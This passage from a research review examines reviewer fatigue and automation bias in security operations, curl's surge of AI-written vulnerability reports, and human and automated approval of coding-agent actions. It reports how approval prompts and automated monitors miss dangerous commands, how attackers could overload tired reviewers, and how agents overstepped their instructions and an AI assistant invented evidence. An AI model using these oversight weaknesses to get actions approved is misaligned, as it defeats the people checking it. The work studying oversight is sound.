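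Starting half of the participants on the Entra alert would have separated the effect of difficulty from the effect of order. Suppose manual analysts who started with S3 met two fewer criteria on their second alert, and those who started with Entra met one more. The average change, a loss of half a criterion, would be the effect of coming second, and the remaining 1.5 criteria would be the difference in difficulty. The half-criterion would still combine tiredness with practice, so the researchers would also need to vary how long people worked before the second alert, perhaps one, two or four hours, and give some of them a break. The results could help a SOC choose a session cap.

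Both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, even though the CSA's figures show that about a third of the manual group's conclusions were wrong. A SOC that scheduled a later review only when an analyst felt unsure would probably miss many of her mistakes.

### Error rates when the AI is wrong

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a Microsoft trial that, unlike the CSA's summaries, gives a separate result for cases in which the assistant was wrong. In the trial, 167 professional analysts each sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Fifty-two analysts worked alone, and 56 saw a verdict and a short justification from Microsoft's phishing agent. The other 59 received the emails in the agent's order, with likely attacks first, but didn't know that an AI was involved.

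The agent had judged every email in the original pool correctly, so Bono created its mistakes. To make a missed attack, Bono changed the agent's verdict on a malicious email to "not malicious" and added a plausible justification. Each queue contained one such missed attack and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict. The analysts who saw verdicts knew that "malicious" was right about 80 percent of the time and "not malicious" about 95 percent.

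| Agent's verdict | Analyst's possible error | Error rate with verdicts | Error rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | Missing an attack | 12% | 18% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | Missing an attack | 46% | 17% |
| "Not malicious", correct | Raising a false alarm | 14% | 35% |
| "Malicious", wrong | Raising a false alarm | 54% | 48% |

Only the differences in the second and third rows were statistically significant. When the agent wrongly cleared an attack, analysts who saw its verdict were nearly three times as likely to miss the attack as those who didn't. This is automation bias, and it appeared in a session of under an hour. Analysts spent about 50 minutes on the queue with verdicts and about 57 without, assuming the times the paper labels as seconds are minutes, as the totals imply.

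The main effect of the verdicts was to reduce false alarms. In a queue with five attacks and 20 harmless emails, these rates give about 3.2 false alarms per analyst with verdicts and 7.1 without. The number of missed attacks per analyst was almost the same, at 0.94 with verdicts and 0.89 without. The agent in this queue missed one attack in five. Taken at face value, the same rates imply that verdicts would reduce missed attacks only if the agent missed fewer than about one in six.

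Signal detection theory helps explain the extra misses. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts had a d′ of about 1.2 on the emails it had cleared, compared with 1.3 for those working alone. Their criterion, c, was about 0.49 instead of −0.28. The label "not malicious" seems to have made them demand much more evidence before calling an email an attack, without making them much worse at telling attacks from harmless mail. These figures are rough because each analyst saw only one wrongly cleared attack.

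Demanding more evidence was reasonable, since 19 of the 20 cleared emails were harmless. Bono awarded four points for identifying an attack and one for identifying a harmless email, so deferring to these verdicts earned more points on average. On the cleared emails, the analysts working alone would have done better only if a missed attack were more than about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm, which may well be true in a SOC.

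Bono recommends that analysts skip emails the agent has cleared, which is how Microsoft's product already works. Skipping them accounted for 83 percent of the 6.5-fold gain in attacks found per minute calculated for an agent that made no mistakes. But analysts who reviewed cleared emails caught 54 percent of the attacks the agent had missed. At about 1.8 minutes an email, reviewing 20 cleared emails took 36 minutes and caught about half an attack, or roughly 67 minutes per attack caught. Bono, who works for the agent's maker, sees little benefit in that check, but a bank that had just lost money to a phishing email might consider it worthwhile.

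### Explanations and the effort of checking

A persuasive explanation can make a wrong verdict harder to reject. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations sometimes increased over-reliance on AI, but reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem alone. Asking people to decide before they saw the AI's recommendation also reduced over-reliance. *ContextBuddy* (2025) warns that delaying a recommendation can make analysts, especially experienced ones, trust the AI too little. Its designers avoided giving a recommendation and showed analysts the evidence for and against each type of intrusion.

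Analysts' preferences are an uncertain guide to which explanations are safest. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24. Participants were willing to accept less accurate AI output if the explanation seemed relevant and cited evidence. They also wanted short explanations during triage. The study didn't measure how often they would have accepted a wrong verdict, but Bono's false justifications were plausible for the same reasons.

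*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) measured accuracy in a small experiment. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each triaged 16 simulated alerts, four with each of four explanation styles. The order of the styles varied between participants. The CSA's accounts don't report whether the order of its scenarios varied.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (TLX, 0 to 100) |
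|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| "What if" panel showing what would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence display with an optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

The two explanation styles that required the most mental effort produced the most accurate decisions, so a tool that lowers cognitive load isn't necessarily safer. Written reasons were the quickest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. All 16 decisions took only about five minutes in total, though, and an analyst who explores a "what if" panel on her tenth alert may ignore it on her two-hundredth, losing its benefit when she most needs it. Rajhans also had no comparison group without explanations and didn't report separate error rates for wrong recommendations.

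### From investigating to checking

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a field study in a university SOC where two researchers worked as analysts. They found that analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and waiting for results, and only a small fraction of the time making judgements. The researchers built an AI companion that collected the evidence and drafted the report, and six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026.

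The analysts used at least some of the draft on 98 tickets and copied the text unchanged on 35. They sent the companion a follow-up message on only 17. But they sometimes rejected its conclusions. Their verdict matched the companion's on 72 tickets, and they deleted its recommended action on 34. Often they had information it lacked, for example that students on a university network commonly set up the kind of connection that had triggered the alert.

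In all seven outright conflicts, the companion called the alert malicious and the analyst called it benign. The researchers considered only one of these a clear error by the companion and the other six matters of judgement. In another case, the companion invented a suspicious web address, and the analyst found this out only by asking where the address came from. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant, but one case doesn't show how often they would notice such errors. No independent analyst redid the tickets, so the study provides no error rate for the final verdicts.

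Analysts used the companion on only three tickets in its first four weeks. The researchers then made its work easier to check by having it attach screenshots from the original security tools, which its text-only model could not have invented. In the last four weeks of the study, it handled 48 percent of the SOC's tickets.

A screenshot can't show that the AI skipped a search, though, or that a search missed records it should have found. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested AI triage on 1,247 alerts and linked wrongly dismissed attacks to investigations that retrieved no records. For five of the approaches tested, between 97 and 208 of the 225 attack investigations included at least one empty search result. A tired reviewer could therefore start by checking whether the AI found any records before it closed the alert.

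Assistance thus removed much of the clerical work and left the analyst to check and judge. The tedious copying had also spaced out the analyst's decisions. One analyst estimated that a usual ticket took 15 minutes by hand, and closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes with the companion. At those speeds, an analyst who pauses after every 20 tickets would work for five hours between pauses without the companion and about two and a half with it. The comparison is rough, because the manual time is the analyst's own estimate and the analysts chose which tickets to give the companion.

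The spacing changes only if analysts spend the time saved on more tickets. One analyst said the companion left time to examine tickets in more depth, but many SOCs have a backlog that could fill that time. Fuchs (2026) writes in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated in many organisations. Of the 58 security professionals Boughton and Reid surveyed in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in SOC Operations*, 84 percent said that AI had succeeded in filtering or reducing irrelevant alerts, but only 19 percent highly trusted its recommendations, so the rest presumably still want someone to check them.

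### Rarer mistakes

A more accurate assistant makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder for a person to find. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an AI agent missed 14 of 475 real attacks and raised false alarms on 85 of 319 harmless cases. If it performed equally well on 10,000 alerts, 100 of them real attacks, it would wrongly dismiss about three attacks and correctly dismiss about 7,260 harmless alerts. Only about one in 2,500 dismissed alerts would be a real attack. Even a fresh reviewer could easily miss it, as with rare threats in airport screening, and planting test attacks among the dismissed alerts would probably help more than a break.

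Reviewing alerts the AI has flagged as attacks carries a different risk, because the analyst can reject a real attack. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) simulated a system that detected 98.4 percent of attacks and an analyst who recognised 90 percent of those she saw. When she reviewed every alert, false alarms almost disappeared, but final detection fell to 88.5 percent. This follows from her assumed accuracy, since 0.984 × 0.90 is about 0.885. If fatigue lowered that accuracy to 80 percent, detection would drop to about 79 percent. Having a second analyst check the alerts the first wants to dismiss would recover some of the loss.

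### Breaks and session length

None of these studies varied breaks or session length for analysts working with AI. Bono used a fixed queue of 25 emails, Rajhans used 16 alerts, and Banstola and colleagues observed ordinary shifts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes a 40-participant trial that would take alert fatigue into account, but leaves it for future work because of limited resources and ethics-review constraints. More broadly, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* concludes that alert-screening algorithms have advanced faster than evidence of how they work in practice.

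Researchers could test the measures directly by adapting Bono's method. They could extend the queue to four hours, plant a few wrong verdicts in each hour and randomly assign some analysts to take breaks. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 46 to 56 percent in the share of wrongly cleared attacks that analysts miss, they would need about 390 planted errors in the first hour and as many in the last. That would take about 390 analysts with one planted error an hour, or about 56 with seven. With seven, however, the analysts might soon notice that the AI was often wrong and check it more carefully than they would at work.

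## The curl project and the rise in AI-generated vulnerability reports

The analysts in those studies mostly worked through queues that their employers or the researchers controlled. People who maintain free software have less control over their queues, because anyone can report a flaw and AI has made reports easy to write. A well-documented case is curl, a free program and code library for moving data over the internet, with an estimated 30 billion installations. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes figures on his blog and in a weekly email, *Daniel's week*.

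*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how seven experienced maintainers checked curl's security reports. One of them usually replied within an hour, but deciding whether a report described a real vulnerability took a few hours to several days.

### Worthless reports, then accurate ones

In 2019 curl started a bug bounty, which paid people who reported real vulnerabilities. By July 2025, when Stenberg (2025) wrote *Death by a thousand slops*, the bounty had paid more than $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities. About 20 percent of that year's submissions were "AI slop", confident accounts of flaws that did not exist. Only about 5 percent described a real vulnerability, down from more than 15 percent in earlier years, as Stenberg noted when he announced the end of the bounty.

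Each report took three or four people half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Some team members had only about three hours a week for curl, so one bad report could use up all of a volunteer's curl time for the week. According to *Daniel's week* of 20 December 2025, the team received twelve reports in one week that month through HackerOne, the site that handles curl's submissions, and confirmed none of them.

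Skilled users could already get much better results from AI tools. By October 2025 the team had worked through 809 possible problems listed by two AI tools, ZeroPath and Aisle. About 15 percent led to fixes, according to *Daniel's week* of 17 October 2025.

Stenberg ended the bounty on 1 February 2026 and moved security reports from HackerOne to GitHub, which hosts curl's code. The number of reports fell sharply. According to his blog archive, *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, he couldn't tell whether ending the bounty or changing sites caused the drop. He moved back to HackerOne on 1 March because GitHub lacked features the team needed.

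The number of reports then rose to about double the 2025 rate, though curl no longer paid for them. The new reports were also much better. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) put the share of real vulnerabilities at 15 to 16 percent. A report was arriving every 20 hours on average, according to *Daniel's week* of 18 April 2026. At those rates, curl was receiving about 1.3 real vulnerabilities a week, up from one every ten weeks in the first half of 2025. That is about a thirteenfold increase, from roughly four times as many reports.

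Ending the bounty may have discouraged people who sent junk for money, but it did nothing to limit accurate reports. Stenberg (2026) noted in the slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that accurate reports take longer to handle. A maintainer can quickly reject a report about a function that doesn't exist, but if the function exists and misbehaves, she has to work out whether an attacker could use it, write a patch, find out when the mistake entered the code and draft a public warning. The higher share of real flaws should at least weaken the prevalence effect.

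On one Thursday in May 2026, curl received 18 reports within 24 hours, as many as it had received over a two-month period two years earlier (*Daniel's week*, 18 May 2026). In *The pressure*, published later that month, Stenberg wrote that he was spending almost all his days on security reports and that a growing backlog "takes a mental toll". For the first time, his wife had raised concerns about his working hours. By June, the reports had kept him from reviewing many of the code changes waiting for the next release (*Daniel's week*, 5 June 2026).

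These accounts are good evidence of overload, but they don't show how many wrong verdicts the team reached. The emails include one reversal. On a Friday afternoon in April, Stenberg confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the coming release, then decided it was only an ordinary bug. He may have been tired, or the bug may have been hard to classify.

### A month without reports

curl did close its intake. In *curl summer of bliss* (2026), Stenberg announced that the project would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July until the morning of 3 August. Customers with paid support contracts kept their usual service. He also moved the next release back by two weeks, to give the team time for whatever had piled up.

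Afterwards, in *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Within days the maintainers felt relieved, and they returned to new features, documentation and the website, or took time off. One report reached his private email address, and he ignored it. The rules of the public vulnerability catalogue require curl to respond to some critical flaws within 72 hours, but no such flaw came up. Several other open-source projects followed curl's example and took a break.

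Stenberg had expected a flood of reports when the form reopened. The first came after 30 minutes, but only seven arrived that week, and the team had confirmed one, a minor flaw, according to *Daniel's week* of 8 August 2026. In the spring curl had been getting more than one report a day, so at least 33 should have built up during the closure. If their finders had waited to submit them, about 40 reports would have arrived in the first week. A week later the flow was still "rather low", according to Stenberg's August emails.

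Most of the missing reports therefore did not arrive as soon as the form reopened. A general summer lull probably doesn't explain the drop, because reports hardly slowed at other projects that stayed open and had Stenberg on their security teams. Some people may have looked for flaws elsewhere in July, and others may have held back their findings. By early September curl again had an "extensive queue", most of it from Aisle, according to *Daniel's week* of 5 September 2026. Some of those flaws could have been found in July, in which case the closure postponed more work than the first week's reports indicated.

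The break seems to have helped the maintainers, though the evidence is mostly Stenberg's own account. Nobody compared the accuracy of the team's verdicts before and after the break, so this case isn't evidence that rest reduces errors.

The main danger of pausing review is that a serious report arrives while nobody is reading. In May, Stenberg noted that curl's last high-severity vulnerability dated from October 2023. On 15 September, a researcher at Anthropic reported a new one that could let a malicious server run its own code on a computer uploading a file to it. Stenberg thought a successful attack was very unlikely in practice, but the team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. If the same report had come on 1 July, it could have gone unread for 33 days.

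### Reports in autumn 2026

The team took shorter pauses to prepare its September and October releases, but these gave the maintainers little rest. Each time, the team stopped assessing reports for a few days but left the form open, so the queue kept growing. The October release fixed 24 vulnerabilities, and two days later the team had confirmed five more, according to *Daniel's week* of 16 October 2026.

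About ten reports a day arrived over the following days, according to *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026. At 1.5 hours of combined work per report, the low end of Stenberg's 2025 estimate, a week at that rate would take 105 hours. That is 15 hours for each member of a seven-person team, five times what some volunteers had available.

Because of the surge, curl has required people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub since 26 October, as Stenberg (2026) explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. Over 90 percent of recent submissions had been below high severity. Each report takes as much work as before, but more people can help with it. Attackers can also read about a minor flaw before users have the fix. Stenberg accepted this risk because he saw no way to avoid it.

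In November the maintainers received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks important open-source projects. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that he entered the findings into the public tracker over several days to soften the effect on the team. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three weren't bugs at all. Stenberg reported that the last finding had the problem backwards, and that its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it described. A maintainer too tired to check that patch could have made curl less safe by applying it. By 18 November the team had judged all 45 findings but had yet to deal with eleven of the bugs.

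The team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by then. Reports slowed in the week to 21 November, when eight arrived and none proved to be a vulnerability, according to *Daniel's week* of 21 November 2026. Two weeks later, OSS Scanner sent another 25 low-severity findings. The team postponed them until after the 9 December release, and it already had 19 vulnerabilities to announce with that release, according to *Daniel's week* of 5 December 2026.

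### Pressure on triage staff elsewhere

Casey Ellis, who helped build the triage queues at the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, estimates that real and worthless reports have both increased about tenfold. In *Needle problem?* (2026), Ellis writes that obvious junk is quick to close, but a plausible report can take a skilled person an hour to rule out. Because Bugcrowd and others designed their queues so that nobody would dismiss a real flaw, reviewers spend that time on every plausible report.

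Ellis also passes on figures from a talk about Microsoft's queue. Submissions had grown tenfold to about 10,000 a month, while the share with nothing to fix had fallen from a peak of 42 percent to 24 percent. If each of those takes an hour to rule out, the 24 percent takes 2,400 hours a month, or about 15 engineers working full time. At the old volume of about 1,000 a month, even the peak share of 42 percent would have taken only 420 hours, so the work of rejecting bad reports grew nearly sixfold even as their share fell.

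Stenberg's slides quote an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of one large application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would take 1,780 hours, close to a working year for one person, and cost $128,000. The half-hour is an assumption, and it would be low for a report like those curl receives.

The people who respond to attacks are also under pressure. Sabin (2026) interviewed several of them for an October Axios article, *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines*. Troy Bettencourt of Palo Alto Networks said investigations that one consultant could once handle now needed teams of five to 20, and even the company's subcontractors were at full capacity. Samantha Lewis of the security company Armadin said her team had spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed attack programs, many of which didn't work. The interviews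 contain no error rates, and the companies sell help with such attacks. But if spare staff are as scarce as Bettencourt says, a team that makes its reviewers pause may have nobody to cover for them.

### What a pause does to the queue

Suppose a hypothetical team's AI tool produces 60 findings a day, and each takes 12 minutes to review. Two reviewers with five usable hours each can clear 50 a day, so the backlog grows by 10 a day.

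With a volume-triggered pause of 15 minutes after every 10 findings, the pair clear 45 findings a day. Ten findings take a reviewer two hours, so she finishes 20 findings and two pauses in four and a half hours, then gets through another two and a half findings in the last half-hour.

| | No pauses | 15 minutes after every 10 findings |
|---|---|---|
| Findings cleared a day | 50 | 45 |
| Growth in backlog a day | 10 | 15 |
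| Backlog after 20 working days | 200 | 300 |
| Wait for a finding that arrives then | 4 working days | 6.7 working days |

The pauses take up a tenth of the reviewers' time but make the backlog grow 50 percent faster, because the team was already falling behind. If 40 findings arrived each day, the reviewers would finish them all even with the pauses. With 48 a day, they would keep up only without the pauses, which would make the backlog grow by three a day.

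Fewer errors could make up for the lost time. If e₁ is the share of verdicts that are wrong without pauses and e₂ is the share with them, the team reaches at least as many correct verdicts a day when

45 × (1 − e₂) ≥ 50 × (1 − e₁)

If reviewers get 20 percent of findings wrong without pauses, the pauses have to cut that to about 11 percent to break even. If they get 10 percent wrong, the pauses have to eliminate every error. No study of security reviewers has shown that a short break reduces errors by anything close to that much, and breaks did not make Buser's X-ray screeners more accurate.

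But this comparison counts late and wrong verdicts as equally bad. Reviewers can still get to a flaw in the backlog, while they may never look again at one they wrongly dismissed. Suppose 15 percent of findings are real, close to curl's figure for the spring, and pauses lower the share of real flaws that reviewers dismiss from 20 to 15 percent. Wrong dismissals then fall from 1.5 a day to about one, while an extra 0.75 real flaws a day join the backlog. That could be worthwhile if the extra flaws wait only a few days.

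In the invented case they could wait indefinitely, because the backlog never shrinks. A pause triggered by volume therefore makes more sense during a short surge, such as curl's 18 reports in a day, if the team can expect a quieter week to catch up. When the overload is permanent, the team has to reduce the number of findings or the time each one takes, or hire more reviewers.

### Pausing reviewers, pausing the tool, limiting intake or filtering

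The invented team could respond in four ways. The last three keep the backlog level even if the reviewers also take their pauses.

| Measure | Effect on the invented queue | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the reviewers | They clear 45 a day and the backlog grows by 15 | Real flaws wait longer |
| Pause the AI tool | It stops at 45 findings a day | Attackers find the remaining flaws first |
| Limit intake | The team accepts only 45 reports a day | An outsider knows about a flaw and the team doesn't |
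| Filter first | Software removes 15 findings and leaves 45 | The filter removes a real flaw |

Pausing the tool is the simplest solution for a penetration tester who runs it herself, and OWASP's standard already requires testing platforms to have a pause function. Maintainers can't pause tools that other people run. curl could leave Anthropic's programme, which Stenberg has said he may consider if the findings stay so trivial, but other people would keep scanning the code. Maintainers can spread a large batch of findings over several days, as Stenberg did with the 45, so that the team doesn't face them all at once and none is delayed for long.

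Ellis accepts limits on intake as a way to buy time but calls them a Band-Aid, because a flaw is still a risk when its finder isn't allowed to report it. curl's July closure worked well for the people involved, partly because nothing serious happened. Limiting how many reports each person may have open would be less drastic and would push people to send their best findings first. curl limits each contributor to two open proposals for code changes, and Stenberg has asked for rate limits on security reports. A project that closes its regular intake could reduce the danger by keeping a channel open for critical flaws.

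Filtering leaves fewer findings to review without making anyone wait, but it takes time if people do it. If the two reviewers spent two minutes screening each of the 60 findings, they would have time to review only 40 properly, so the screening would have to remove at least 20 to stop the backlog from growing. If software removed 24 percent of the findings, the same share that had nothing to fix in Microsoft's case, about 46 would remain. The reviewers could clear those without pauses and almost clear them with pauses.

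Such a filter would have helped curl little in November, when 41 of Anthropic's 45 findings pointed to a real problem of some kind. It was harder to tell which of them were vulnerabilities, and Stenberg finds that AI tools are still bad at this. The team has instead raised its threshold for calling a flaw a vulnerability, treating more far-fetched flaws as ordinary bugs that need no public warning.

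Shorter reports may be the safest improvement, because they save time without hiding flaws. Stenberg complains that AI-written reports are now hundreds of lines long and repetitive, and curl's vulnerability disclosure policy asks people to explain the problem briefly in their own words. If shorter reports cut the hypothetical team's review time from 12 minutes per finding to 10, the two reviewers would clear all 60 findings a day without pauses, or about 54 with them.

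## Repeated approval of AI agents' actions

When an AI agent asks permission to act, it usually stops until someone answers, whereas a vulnerability report can wait in a queue while the maintainers do something else. The person answering is often also waiting for the agent to finish the work, so after dozens of harmless requests they have good reason to click "approve" without reading.

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps, such as reading files and running commands. Most of the evidence on approval fatigue comes from companies that make coding agents.

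### How an agent asks permission

Many coding agents work inside a sandbox, a restricted area that limits the damage they can do. By default, OpenAI's Codex can read files, edit a chosen folder and run commands there without asking. OpenAI explains that when Codex needs to go outside the sandbox, it requests approval and waits. If refused, it looks for a safer route or stops. In manual mode, Anthropic's Claude Code can read and search files freely but asks before it runs a command or changes a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

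A SOC agent could work the same way, searching logs by itself but stopping to show the analyst its evidence before isolating a laptop. But an analyst who refuses a justified containment step leaves an attacker in the network, whereas a programmer who refuses a request usually loses only time. The data from coding agents mostly concern wrongful approvals, not wrongful refusals.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 21 agent systems and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent is running. Most of these prompts concern a single command or call, and many show little more than the raw command. Prompts that show every change to a file or summarise a whole plan give the reviewer more to judge by, but they are less common.

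Each of the usual ways to reduce the number of prompts has a cost.

| Method | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| "Always allow" button | The same kind of action never prompts again | Permissions grow with each click and seldom shrink |
| Sandbox | Actions inside it need no approval; Anthropic reported 84 percent fewer prompts | It protects only as well as someone has configured it |
| Approval of a whole plan | One decision replaces many | The reviewer sees less of each step |
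| Screening by risk | Only risky actions prompt | Someone has to trust the software's estimate of risk |

Wang and colleagues found that risk screening was the most promising approach in published tests, but in April 2026 they identified no product that had fully adopted it. OpenAI, Anthropic and the code-editor company Cursor now offer automated reviewers that do something similar.

### Approval rates

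Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic reported 93 percent in an earlier post. The company thinks such a high rate suggests many people are clicking by reflex, though it accepts that most of the requests are probably safe.

Approval rates could be high because most requests are safe, not because reviewers are bored, since automated reviewers also approve nearly everything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 720 went outside the sandbox, and the automated reviewer approved 713, or 99 percent. In a separate test, the same reviewer refused about 90 percent of invented cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. A reviewer can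 evidently approve nearly everything in ordinary use and still stop most dangerous actions. By that comparison, people who approve 97 percent are not unusually lenient.

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. They may read plans more carefully, or they may just want the work done differently.

Many users avoid approval prompts altogether. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". The Decoder reported that even new Claude Code users automatically approve everything in about 20 percent of sessions. A session cap would not help these users, because they have already stopped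 reviewing.

The makers' figures on interruptions are harder to compare. In OpenAI's sample, manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times, and the automated reviewer reduced that to three. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that about 7 percent of chats in Cursor's version lead to at least one interruption, whereas some business customers previously had about 40 percent of actions blocked. The 7 percent is a share of chats, not actions, and a chat can contain many actions, so the share of actions that interrupt someone is probably well below 7 percent.

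### A dangerous command among the prompts

An approval rate can't show whether a reviewer is careful unless someone knows which requests were dangerous. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a study that the testers believed was about coding. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

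The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught only six that the automated reviewer missed, so having a person check everything it allowed would have raised the total from 937 to 943.

Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This is some of the most direct evidence that approval decisions get worse with repetition, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start. They had also usually been working longer, so it is hard to separate the effect of repeated decisions from the effect of time spent working.

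Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands at each stage, so the drop could mean either that they became worse at recognising danger or only that they became less willing to refuse.

Testers missed about 83 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, so fatigue explains the smaller part of the failures even if it caused the entire later drop in the catch rate. A break that fully restored a tester after 50 prompts would raise the catch rate from about 5 percent to only 17 percent.

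The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, so an analyst protecting her employer's network may read more carefully. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the study to support making automated review the default for many customers. In an earlier, less favourable post, Anthropic reported that the automated reviewer had missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude Code overstepped, and conceded that replacing careful manual approval with it was arguably a step backwards. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

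### A model of a reviewer who tires

If each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, requiring approval for more actions could increase the number of dangerous ones that get through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this for a coding agent with a guard, software that decides which actions a person must review.

The guard gives each action a risk score, s, from 0 to 100. Fixed rules score the clear cases, and a small language model, Claude Haiku, scores the rest. If s is below a threshold, θ, the action runs. Otherwise the guard sends it to the reviewer, so a lower θ means the reviewer sees more actions.

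Her reliability, r, is the chance that she stops a dangerous action. It depends on ℓ, the number of requests she has already handled, and C, the number she can handle before she starts to tire:

r(ℓ) = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)]

With C at 25, she makes no mistakes up to a load of 25. Each further request lowers her reliability by two percentage points. At a load of 50 she stops half of the dangerous actions she sees, and at 65 or more she stops one in five.

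#### Choosing what to send

Turan also assigns a cost to each of the guard's decisions.

| Correct treatment of the action | Cost if the guard lets it run | Cost if the guard sends it to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Run it | 0 | 1 |
| Ask for approval | 5 | 0 |
| Block it | 50 | 1 |

Suppose each action is either safe or should be blocked. Sending it to the reviewer carries a penalty of 1 either way, while letting it run carries an expected penalty of 50 times the probability that it should be blocked. The guard should therefore send any action with more than a 2 percent chance that it should be blocked. With penalties this uneven and a reviewer who never tires, it will send almost every action.

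Turan tested the guard on 125 actions, weighted towards hard cases such as disguised deletion commands and harmless commands that looked alarming. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked. To see how debatable these labels were, Turan had a language model relabel the actions in the role of three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The "pragmatic" reviewer labelled 87 actions safe and the "cautious" one 45.

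The guard's own ranking was fairly good. Turan measures it by the share of dangerous actions among those the guard lets run, averaged over every possible cut-off, so lower is better. Haiku scored 0.374 and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet, scored 0.351. With these labels, a perfect ranking would score about 0.30 and a random one about 0.66. But Haiku gave some dangerous actions such low risk scores that it could catch them all only by sending nearly every safe action for review as well.

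#### Results with a tiring reviewer

Turan then varied the threshold and counted the dangerous actions that got through, either because the guard let them run or because the simulated reviewer approved them. "Dangerous" covers both the actions that needed approval and those that should be blocked.

| Capacity, C | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through if the guard sent everything |
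|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With C at 25, the best policy sent the reviewer 80 of the 125 actions and let through about 35 of the 83 dangerous ones. Sending her all 125 let through about 47, because each request past her capacity made her less reliable on every later dangerous action, until her reliability reached its minimum. With ten dangerous actions still to come, one needless request would add 0.2 missed actions on average.

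Turan assumed the capacity, the rate of decline and the minimum rather than measuring fatigue in people, and acknowledges that the advantage of sending fewer actions for review follows from those assumptions. The simulation shows that more review can reduce safety if people tire in roughly this way, but a SOC can't use it to determine how many requests an analyst can handle.

The count also treats all 83 dangerous actions alike, although in the cost table, letting a blockable action run is ten times as bad as skipping an approval. A reviewer who approves one of the 52 actions that only needed approval may be making the right decision. The best share of actions to send for review could change if Turan added up costs instead of counting actions.

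Turan's reviewer also never rests. If a pause after every 25 requests reset her load to zero, then under the same formula she would review all 125 actions without a mistake, with only four pauses. Pausing after a set number of requests would then be far better than sending her fewer actions. But this assumes that a short pause fully restores her judgement, which is also untested, and the ten-minute breaks in Buser's X-ray experiment did not improve accuracy.

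An attacker could also deliberately overload a reviewer who is getting tired, so that she approves something harmful. In Turan's simulation, sending the reviewer fewer routine requests delayed this but did not prevent it.

### Enforced breaks and rotation

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that prolonged use of AI agents wears down the skills people need to oversee them. To protect reviewers' attention, they want employers to enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, and divide long-running oversight among several people in shifts. The position paper reports no trial of these measures and doesn't specify how long a session or break should be.

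Mitchell and colleagues cite only one source for enforced breaks, Helton and Russell's *Rest is best* (2015). *Rest is best* examines how rest and task interruptions affect vigilance and, as its title indicates, favours rest. Like Mackworth's clock, it belongs to a line of research in which breaks help people detect rare signals. This makes it plausible that enforced breaks would help someone watching an agent for occasional problems, but it is indirect evidence for someone who must judge one command after another.

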